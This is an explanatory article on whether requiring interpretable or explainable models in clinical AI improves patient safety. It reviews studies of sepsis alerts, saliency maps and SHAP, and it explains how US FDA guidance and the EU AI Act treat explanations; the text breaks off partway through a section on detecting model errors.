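# Does Requiring Interpretable Models in Clinical AI Make Patients Safer?

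## What is an interpretable clinical AI, and how might it protect patients?

Clinical AI is software that finds patterns in past patients' records or images and uses them to help clinicians detect disease, predict its course or choose a treatment. An interpretable clinical AI is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. But many of the most accurate models combine so many numbers that even their developers can't trace how they reached a particular answer, which is why people call them black boxes. Regulators, hospitals and ethicists have asked for models that clinicians can understand, or at least for explanations to go with the ones they can't. Much of the argument is that clinicians who see the reasons behind a piece of advice should be better at spotting bad advice, so patients should come to less harm.

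### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that kills roughly 11 million people a year, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a neural network that uses vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other illnesses to estimate every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report that when the score crosses a threshold, the next nurse to open the patient's chart sees an alert with the model's top reasons for it. The nurse can respond that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.

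In an invented example, the main reason for the warning is a fast pulse, and the nurse knows the patient has just used an asthma inhaler, which speeds up the heart. A nurse who sees the reasons can discount the alert, while one who sees only the warning must either assess the patient from scratch or take the warning on faith. But a fast pulse is also a textbook sign of infection, so the same list of reasons could persuade a nurse who doesn't know about the inhaler, and who wasn't particularly worried about the patient, to ring the doctor.

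The San Diego study can't show which of these happens more often, because it compared the months before and after the alerts began, and every alert came with reasons. There was plenty of wrong advice to reject, since only 20.1% of the model's alarms were correct in earlier testing at the same sensitivity.

### Readable models, added explanations and paperwork

People use "transparency" to mean interpretable models, post hoc explanations or documentation, which are very different things to ask of a developer.

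The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use, is an interpretable model. It gives points for how far readings such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate are from normal, and a nurse can add them up on paper. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, gives linear formulas with few terms and shallow decision trees as other standard examples. These models need no explanation afterwards because the user can read the calculation itself. They may be less accurate, however. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, an interview study with English hospital staff, cites evidence that machine-learning models recognise sepsis better than the simple scores do.

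COMPOSER's list of reasons is a post hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterward. Such an account is faithful if it matches what actually determined the output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the match can never be complete, because a simpler stand-in that reproduced everything the black box computed would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the black box. On this argument, an added explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The argument is a bit weaker than it seems, because a summary can leave things out and still be accurate about what it includes, but it does mean that faithfulness should be tested for each method rather than assumed.

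Documentation describes the model in general: its purpose, training data, tests and limits, often on a standard form called a model card. *Is accuracy enough?*, a 2026 article on AI in clinical neurophysiology, uses "explainability" only for the reasons behind a decision and "transparency" for openness about data, logic and validation. A San Diego nurse could learn from a model card that most alarms are false, which is useful, but the card would contain nothing about the nurse's current patient.

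Many researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review, treats interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as an active ability to produce reasons for an audience. It also describes a middle case in which neural networks produce their own prototypes or attention maps as part of the calculation. Those explanations aren't post hoc, but nobody could follow the whole calculation by hand.

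### What clinicians actually see

Most research on medical images uses saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly drove the output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. The most common single method was Grad-CAM, which produces these maps.

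A feature attribution does the equivalent job for a list of inputs, giving each one (age, blood pressure, lactate) a share of the output. COMPOSER's top reasons are an example. SHAP, a popular version, uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result among the players.

Another approach is to show similar past cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this approach with photographs of skin conditions. The software retrieved similar-looking images with the same label as its prediction, so when the prediction was wrong, the user saw images of the wrong disease. A counterfactual explanation instead shows the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different prediction.

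A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, now generated by a large language model. In the dermatology experiments, GPT-4V wrote the rationales but a different model made the diagnoses, so the rationales were only plausible arguments for that model's answers.

All of these differ from a bare confidence score, such as "melanoma, 83%", which shows how certain the model is but not why. The score is a useful baseline, because an explanation that helps no more than the score adds nothing to the decision. Xu and colleagues therefore gave one group only the prediction and its confidence. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made the same comparison with 1,626 people who judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions, and found that explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Shashikumar,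 Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, used a related idea in COMPOSER, which prevents some false alarms, without explaining anything, by marking unfamiliar patients as indeterminate instead of issuing a prediction.

### From a rule to a safer patient

*The pediatric AI readiness framework*, a 2026 proposal for AI in children's medicine, makes the usual safety case that explanations help users notice implausible outputs, recognise situations outside the model's scope, and rely on the model to the right degree. A legal requirement can reduce harm in this way only if several things happen in sequence.

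For the rule to protect patients through explanations, a developer or hospital has to respond by showing the clinician an explanation, not just filing a document. The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons the model actually used. Otherwise it is a poor guide to whether those reasons were bad. The clinician has to read it during a shift and then reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice. Some of the wrong advice rejected has to be advice that would have hurt a patient and that no later check would have caught.

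Every one of these is an empirical question, and success at one step isn't evidence about the next. Doctors might like heat maps, and read them, and go on making exactly the same decisions. The losses also compound. If a rule worked four times in five at each of the five steps, independently, it would work all the way through about a third of the time. An interpretable model gets faithfulness for free but leaves the later steps as uncertain as before. (Explanations might also protect patients by routes that skip the bedside, for instance when a developer uses one to find a fault before release.)

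Researchers use several terms for how clinicians respond to a model's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own checking. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Researchers can count these behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. So a questionnaire showing that explanations raise trust is not evidence that they improve decisions.

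Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right, or how closely their trust in an AI matches how often it is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example of poor calibration. Participants got 37.0% of a hard set of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, even though their confidence had risen.

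### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose the AI is right a fraction p of the time. Let r be how often the clinician ends up right when the AI is right, and s how often the clinician ends up right when the AI is wrong. Then

team accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·s

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) breaks down yes-or-no decisions in the same way. A correct final decision comes either from following right advice or from overriding wrong advice, so s is the share of wrong advice that the clinician overrides. With more than two options, s is lower than that share, because a clinician can reject one wrong answer and pick another.

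The reason to keep r and s apart is that team accuracy can rise while the clinician gets worse at catching errors. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who can't tell its good advice from its bad, and so follows half of it at random. They then imagine two explanations that have opposite effects on behaviour. Working out r and s for each gives this:

| | Advice followed | r | s | Team accuracy |
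|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation that makes people choosier | 30% | 43% | 100% | 60% |
| Explanation that makes people more compliant | 90% | 86% | 0% | 60% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by ten points, but the person catches every AI error with one and none with the other. A study that reported only accuracy would rate them equally. More generally, if people can't distinguish right advice from wrong, any explanation that makes them follow more of it will raise their accuracy on average, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. A person who follows all of the advice is only as accurate as the AI.

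Real experiments show milder versions of this. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to choose a drug for each of 15 written cases. The students got advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and some also got the model's reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. In the formula's terms, r went up and s went down, and the net effect was an improvement of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9).

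Khanna and colleagues argue that the same explanation has both effects because a language model writes its reasons from the details of the case, with no access to the truth, so its argument for a wrong answer is as fluent as its argument for a right one. Readers treat a good argument as a sign of a good answer. That is sensible with people, because a doctor who is unsure tends to hedge or stumble, but the AI's explanations push readers towards its answer by about the same amount whether it is right or wrong. This raises r by persuading some doubters when the AI is right, and lowers s because, when the AI is wrong, it talks some people out of the correct answer they would otherwise have given.

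To raise s, an explanation has to look different to the reader when the advice is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) achieved this with mazes, where the explanation traced the path behind the AI's answer and a person could check the path directly. Few clinical explanations can be checked this way. A nurse can confirm that the pulse is fast, but that doesn't settle whether the patient has sepsis. Still, r and s don't always trade off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, with no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

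### Why a test-case score is not a harm rate

A patient safety outcome is a measured effect on patients, such as death, a complication, a missed diagnosis or delayed treatment. Boussina and colleagues measured one as their main outcome, deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis. The percentage points that Khanna and colleagues report don't measure a patient safety outcome, because no patient took the drugs the students chose.

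It is hard to infer effects on patients from experimental results. Experimenters choose the cases and how often the AI is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the general public, each person saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, and half the pictures in the pool were melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles people photograph at home. Test conditions also remove most of the ways clinicians protect patients. The primary care doctors in the same paper, working from photographs without AI, ranked the correct condition first only 11.5% of the time. In a clinic they could have examined the patient, ordered a biopsy or referred to a dermatologist.

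Team accuracy also counts a needless phone call and a missed case of sepsis as one mistake each, though the missed case is likely to do more harm. The San Diego nurses received about 235 alerts a month and answered roughly 55% of them, or about 130, by saying they would notify a doctor. If only a fifth of alerts were correct, as in the earlier testing, at least 80 of those calls concerned patients without sepsis. Judged by team accuracy, that would look like heavy over-reliance on the alerts, but it may well be the right way to run an emergency department.

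The same goes for the 3.3-point gain among the medical students, which counts all wrong decisions as equally bad. The benefit of the explanations would disappear if a wrong decision did about three and a half times as much harm when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and the experiment did not measure that ratio. Most research on medical images has not got this far. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 41 looked at whether clinicians understood the explanations, 36 at trust, and 11 at safety in any form. The safety measures were things like how often clinicians followed advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, rather than what happened to patients.

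## What do medical AI rules actually require to be explained?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers of clinical AI to use an interpretable model. Their rules mostly call for a description of the software: its purpose, the data behind it, its test results and, in some cases, what it took into account for a particular patient. A developer could satisfy nearly all of this with a well-documented black-box model. The rules differ more in who receives the description and in what a developer gains or loses by providing it.

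### The American exemption

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted clinical decision support software that meets four conditions. The software can't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing. It has to work from medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and published studies. It has to support the decisions of a health professional, which rules out software for patients. Its developer also has to intend that the professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and so not rely mainly on them.

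This reviewability condition is the closest US device law comes to requiring an explanation. It depends on what the developer intends, so a tool can meet it even if the clinicians who use it never look at the basis for its recommendations.

FDA explains how it reads the condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language the general method, the data and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. FDA thinks it helps if clinicians can see how the logic applied to their patient, which interpretable models show best. But it accepts a summary of the general approach, such as machine learning, and allows any alternative that lets a clinician review the basis.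 FDA's recommendations do not include providing evidence that the displayed reasons are faithful to the model.

Two of FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether software counts as a device. One program searches a database of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. FDA doesn't regard it as a device because the doctor gets the full reports, the studies that best match the patient, and the drugs' warnings. Another program ranks approved depression treatments in much the same way, but FDA regards it as a device solely because its developer doesn't supply the full reports or point out the matching studies.

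A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails in a similar way. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA objects that the doctor can't tell which information from the record the tool uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation. The FDA comes close to asking for a feature attribution with that last objection.

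A developer who stays outside device law avoids FDA review before sale and the duty to report malfunctions afterwards. Lawyers at the firm Katten, writing in the National Law Review, advise developers who want to stay outside it to invest in labelling and interfaces that support clinicians' own judgment. Developers don't have to explain anything, but the reviewability condition gives them an incentive to, because those who do can avoid FDA regulation.

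The exemption lets explanation substitute for FDA review. It sets no minimum accuracy, so on paper a mediocre tool could qualify if its developer discloses the test results, while a more accurate tool whose developer discloses nothing would need review. The exemption is good for patients if clinicians who can see the basis for a tool's recommendations catch the errors that review would have kept out. If they can't, it removes a check and puts little in its place.

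The incentive also doesn't apply to much of clinical AI. Software that reads scans or skin photographs is a device whatever it shows the user, so a developer gains no exemption by adding a saliency map. FDA's list of devices also includes software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, partly because urgent decisions leave too little time to review the basis for the alert. On that reading, a tool like COMPOSER is a device no matter how good its list of reasons is.

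### What FDA changed in January 2026

According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a briefing from a law firm with a life sciences practice, the previous version of FDA's guidance, from 2022, required software to offer more than one recommendation to be exempt from device rules. FDA now says it won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Cooley describes such software as able to count as exempt, but FDA still holds that it doesn't meet the statutory conditions. FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules, so it could change its mind without new legislation.

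The change makes reviewability more important, because a doctor who gets one option can simply accept it, whereas choosing from a list takes at least some thought.

FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. A program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA interprets urgency broadly. If software uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need to be hospitalized, FDA considers it support for a time-critical decision, and therefore a device.

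FDA's reason for excluding urgent uses has changed, though. In 2022 it mostly argued that time-critical software directs clinicians instead of supporting them. According to another article in the National Law Review, FDA has now dropped most of that language and considers time pressure when it asks whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice. Many of the examples still cite both reasons.

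FDA now also discusses automation bias under reviewability. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation can help only with errors of commission, because when no alert appears, the clinician has no reasons to review. FDA argues that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information.

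Cooley calls this controversial, pointing out that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers and that FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The article's age isn't a strong objection to the general point, which Khanna and colleagues' 2025 results with medical students support. But those students weren't working under emergency department time pressure, so FDA's more specific claim about urgency has little support. That claim matters because FDA uses it to decide which explanations count. If a nurse with an hour and a nurse with thirty seconds saw the same list of reasons, FDA would consider only the first able to review it.

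### Software that has to go through device review

Developers whose software fails the conditions need evidence that it is safe and effective, but US device law doesn't require them to make the model understandable. In June 2024, FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. They encourage developers to tell clinicians, patients and others about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". The principles are voluntary, and those two words let a developer who has no account of the logic leave it out. FDA went further into format in a January 2025 draft on AI devices, which included a sample model card. (A separate US rule obliged vendors of certified health record software to supply model card information, and the government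 has since moved to repeal it.)

Generative AI that writes text is hard to fit into this scheme. Some of FDA's January 2026 examples are tasks people already give to language models, such as proposing a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) or drafting a summary from a radiologist's written findings. FDA is willing to leave both unregulated, even when they end in a single diagnosis, if the doctor reviews and finalises the result and the software meets the other conditions. But a developer can point a doctor to the matching studies only if the software worked from an identifiable set of studies. A language model that answers from its training alone doesn't, although a developer can connect one to a library of sources. The model can always write a plausible basis for its recommendation, and FDA's recommendations for reviewability don't include a way to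 check whether that is the real basis.

### The EU's AI Act

In the EU, developers must provide information as well as undergo device review, so they can't avoid review by explaining more. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under certain EU product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, says in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026) that this covers roughly Class IIa devices and above, where Class I is the lowest risk. These classes include most diagnostic and decision support software.

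According to guidance from MDCG (2025), the group of national authorities that coordinates EU device policy, devices that hospitals make for their own use under the regulation's in-house exemption aren't high-risk. A European hospital that built its own sepsis model, as researchers at UC San Diego did with COMPOSER, could therefore fall outside the duties below.

Under Article 13 in the European Commission's consolidated text, the developer must design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer (whoever uses it, such as a hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks. They need to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

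Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys a sepsis alert from a company. The company would have to tell the hospital how accurate the alerts are and what could make them less accurate. If the alerts came with reasons, the instructions would have to describe that feature, but nothing in the list requires the company to build it. The phrase "sufficiently transparent" is vague enough that a regulator or court might one day interpret it as requiring more, and the technical standards that should clarify it are late.

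Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system while it is running. The developer must supply the system in a way that lets them understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. It is unusual for a statute to include a finding from psychology, but this one requires only awareness, and a nurse can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong alert. Article 14 sets no target for how often clinicians should reach the right decision when the AI is wrong. It also mentions the "tools and methods available" for interpretation but does not require any.

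Neither article gives patients anything directly. Their right to an explanation comes from Article 86, which entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, so it describes what the hospital did rather than how the model works.

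Article 86 doesn't apply to most medical devices, however. It covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, the list of product laws. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a guide to one part of Annex III by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, identifies two healthcare uses in that part, emergency triage and public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for services. According to the European Commission, Annex III covers AI that evaluates whether a person is eligible for preventive screening, for example, but not AI that only identifies people who need preventive care, unless someone uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

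Article 86 of the EU AI Act would let a woman demand an explanation if a public health service's AI turned her down for breast screening, but not if she was screened and both the AI and the radiologist missed her cancer. EU data protection law probably wouldn't help in the second case either, because its right to information about the logic of automated decisions applies mainly where no human had a real part in the decision, and the radiologist did.

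Triage is a harder case because a triage system can be both a medical device and an entry in Annex III. Eglovitch reports that the Commission's draft guidelines put such a system under Annex I if it meets the conditions for devices, so it is debatable whether a patient given low priority could still use Article 86.

### When the European duties begin

None of the duties in Articles 13 and 14 applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. Lawmakers explained the change partly by the delay in preparing standards.

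A device already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that, and Cooley notes that a company may go on selling new units of the same model. A diagnostic tool that goes on sale in early 2028 could therefore stay in use for years without Article 13 or Article 14 applying to it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline may cover some state-run hospitals.

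The amendments didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, not just Articles 13 and 14. As written, it also puts a system that was on the market before December 2027 outside Article 86, unless its developer significantly redesigns it. Patients are unlikely to get much use out of the right before December 2027.

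The duties could also shrink before they start. Industry associations lobbied to have the AI rules for devices applied only through device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and the European Parliament supported moving devices to the part of Annex I where that happens. Lawmakers did this for machinery but not for medical devices, though they let the Commission limit specific requirements where device law already gives equivalent or better protection. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, this power covers Articles 13 and 14, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to act. The Medical Device Regulation already requires instructions that cover a device's purpose, performance and risks, so Article 13 looks easier to trim than Article 14. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main rulebook for medical AI and leave the AI Act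 only a limited role.

### What the UK plans

The UK is developing its own new rules. In September 2025 the MHRA launched an expert commission, which published its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a year later. According to the MHRA's summary, *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), the main conclusion is that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life, and involve the whole health system. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026), but they aren't yet law.

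Much of the Commission's discussion of transparency concerns telling people that AI is involved and what is known about it. HTN, a health technology news outlet, summarises the recommendations as covering openness about AI in care pathways, clearer information for device users, and better communication about safety concerns. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, told Healthcare Management that patients want to know when AI is in use, that it supports clinicians rather than replacing them, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. A hospital could tell patients all of this even if nobody understood how the model worked.

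The Commission's recommendations on monitoring may matter more for safety. It proposes staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management compares to a learner driver's L-plates, so that a new tool would reach patients in steps. It also wants continuous monitoring for as long as a tool is in use. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) adds that the Commission suggests stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

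Monitoring can catch problems that no explanation would show a clinician. If a hospital replaced its laboratory equipment and the share of sepsis alarms that were false gradually rose from 80% to 90%, a nurse who saw one alert at a time, each with sensible-looking reasons, would have little chance of noticing. Someone who tracked that share every month would see the change fairly quickly, without needing to understand the model.

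The table sets out what each of these measures asks for.

| Measure | What someone must explain | To whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reviewability condition | The basis for a recommendation: inputs, general method, data, test results, facts about the patient | The clinician | Optional: a condition of escaping device law. FDA's guidance on it isn't binding |
| 2024 transparency principles (US, Canada, UK) | The device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available" | Clinicians, patients and others | None |
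| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's purpose, accuracy, risks and limits, and how to interpret its output | The hospital or other deployer | Binding for medical devices from 2 August 2028, with exemptions for older products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capacities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | The people who oversee the system | Same as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected | Binding, but not for most medical devices |
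| UK National Commission | When AI is in use, what is known about a tool, and safety concerns | Patients and clinicians | Recommendations that the government has accepted |

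## Do the explanations describe what the model really did?

The rules leave faithfulness largely to developers. Researchers have tested it for years, mostly on images, with mixed results. Some kinds of explanation follow the model's calculation, while others would look much the same if the model had learned nothing. Even an explanation that follows the calculation closely may not help anyone work out whether the answer is right, and the safety argument depends on that help.

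### From pixels to a heat map

An image classifier uses the brightness of every pixel to calculate a score for each finding on its list, such as pneumonia. The simplest kind of saliency map shows how much the pneumonia score for one X-ray would change if each pixel in turn were very slightly brighter. That rate of change is the gradient. Pixels with a large effect on the score get a strong colour, and pixels with no effect stay blank.

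A gradient describes only small changes, though. If a network is already certain of pneumonia, slightly changing one pixel may not affect the score, even in the middle of the diseased area. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients as the image changes in steps from solid black to the real X-ray, so that the amounts credited to each pixel sum to the total change in score. Instead of using gradients, occlusion blurs one small window of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

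Grad-CAM works on regions instead of pixels. The deeper layers of a typical image network hold a set of coarse grids, each showing where a learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM takes the last set of grids, weights each one by how strongly the score responds to it, adds them up, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray. The map is blurry because the grids are coarse. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), each grid cell covered about 6 mm of the mammogram.

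### Splitting up a risk score

SHAP divides a prediction among inputs that work together. In an invented example, a sepsis model predicts a 10% risk for the average patient and 60% for one patient, because of a fast pulse and a high lactate (a blood chemical that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen). SHAP must split the extra 50 points between the two. It estimates what the model would predict from one value alone by filling in the other from a sample of other patients and averaging the predictions. If the model predicts 20% with only the pulse and 30% with only the lactate, each input's credit depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages the credit over both orders.

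| Order | Points added by pulse | Points added by lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse, then lactate | 10 | 40 |
| Lactate, then pulse | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

These averages are the Shapley values, and they always add up to the full difference, which here is 50 points. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so a model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion. In practice, SHAP therefore approximates the values.

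The shares are correct but can still mislead. Suppose a nurse knows that an inhaler caused the fast pulse, subtracts the pulse's 20 points from the predicted 60% and gets a risk of 40%. The model's prediction without the fast pulse is 30%, because in this model a fast pulse raises the predicted risk more when lactate is also high. Another model might predict 30% with the fast pulse alone, 40% with the high lactate alone and 60% with both. The nurse's subtraction would be right for that model, but the screen would show the same "pulse 20, lactate 30". The shares also depend on which patients' records fill in the missing values, so a comparison with intensive care patients would give different numbers from a comparison with all arriving patients.

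### Scrambling the network

If a map would look the same whatever the network had learned, it can't be explaining the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers it had learned) with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

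Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no learning.

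Integrated gradients was harder to judge. The signs of the pixels' shares changed almost as soon as the randomising started, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible many layers later, so a viewer could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation. The same is presumably true of a map that neatly outlines the ribs and heart in an X-ray.

Those networks sorted digits, clothes and everyday photographs, and the choice of images affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation passed. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from a random network's maps. So the 2018 result may be unfair to some methods, since when a picture shows a single bird, a map can highlight little else. But passing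 shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, not that it depends on it in the right way.

### Pointing at the right place

The best-known medical test, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), compared saliency maps with radiologists' markings. It applied seven methods to networks trained to detect ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others marked the same X-rays for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its maps overlapped the reference about a quarter less than the three radiologists' markings did. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. The networks were excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes, yet the hottest point of the map fell on the device only a little over a third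 of the time.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reused 520 of these findings to test newer networks. The saliency map's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes the image as a grid of patches. Radiologists scored 88.8%.

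However, these numbers don't measure faithfulness. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a misplaced map could result from either the method or the network. If a network had learned to recognise a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it, a map centred on the drain would count as a miss even though it correctly showed what the network had used.

Jaheen's mammography study separates the two possibilities better. It covers 1,345 views of breasts with cancer and three networks that distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer in 58% of views of less dense breasts but only 44% of views of dense ones, where white tissue can hide a tumour. Differences between the cases accounted for about half of that gap, chiefly because cancers in dense breasts were more often specks of calcium. The remaining eight points or so weren't statistically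 significant after correction for multiple tests.

Jaheen then tested faithfulness directly by erasing part of each image. In 94% to 99% of views, erasing the pixels the map marked most strongly lowered the network's score more than erasing those it marked least. So the maps did mark pixels the networks were using, even though they often missed the cancer. Painting over the cancer itself showed that the scores depended on it less in dense breasts. Some of the maps that missed the cancer were therefore fair descriptions of networks that weren't relying much on it.

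### Deleting what the map marks

When a saliency map is tested by erasing pixels, the result depends on what replaces them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or clear. The test removed patches of each scan, starting with those the map ranked most important, and averaged the model's confidence along the way. A lower average is better, because removing the patches that matter most should reduce the model's confidence early. When the model ignored the removed patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, against 0.512 for removal in random order. Painting the patches black nearly eliminated the difference, with Grad-CAM at 0.347 and random order at 0.355.

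The model's confidence collapsed whichever patches were blacked out, probably because it had never seen a scan with black squares in it. Having the model ignore the patches is the better test, but a developer who tested with black squares could honestly report that Grad-CAM was no better than chance. The model was only 57% accurate, but that matters less than it might seem because a map can faithfully describe an inaccurate model.

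Newer systems do worse. Vision-language models write answers to questions about an image, and developers often display a heat map of the image patches the model weighted most while writing. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) checked these maps by greying out each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and recording how far the answer shifted. For three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, the patches given more weight tended to affect the answer slightly less, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. The correlation was −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model tested on a coarser grid.

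LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any use of the image for the map to describe. Sadanandan and Behzadan also stress that no vision-language model put more than 22% of its heat inside radiologists' outlines. That figure is weaker evidence than the greying-out results, because one of the ordinary X-ray classifiers they used as a control put only 21% there.

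### Can a map give away a mistake?

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps look different when the model is wrong. They used 25,554 X-rays from Stanford, two hospitals in Hanoi, and the hospital where they had trained their two networks. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, so the test included many errors.

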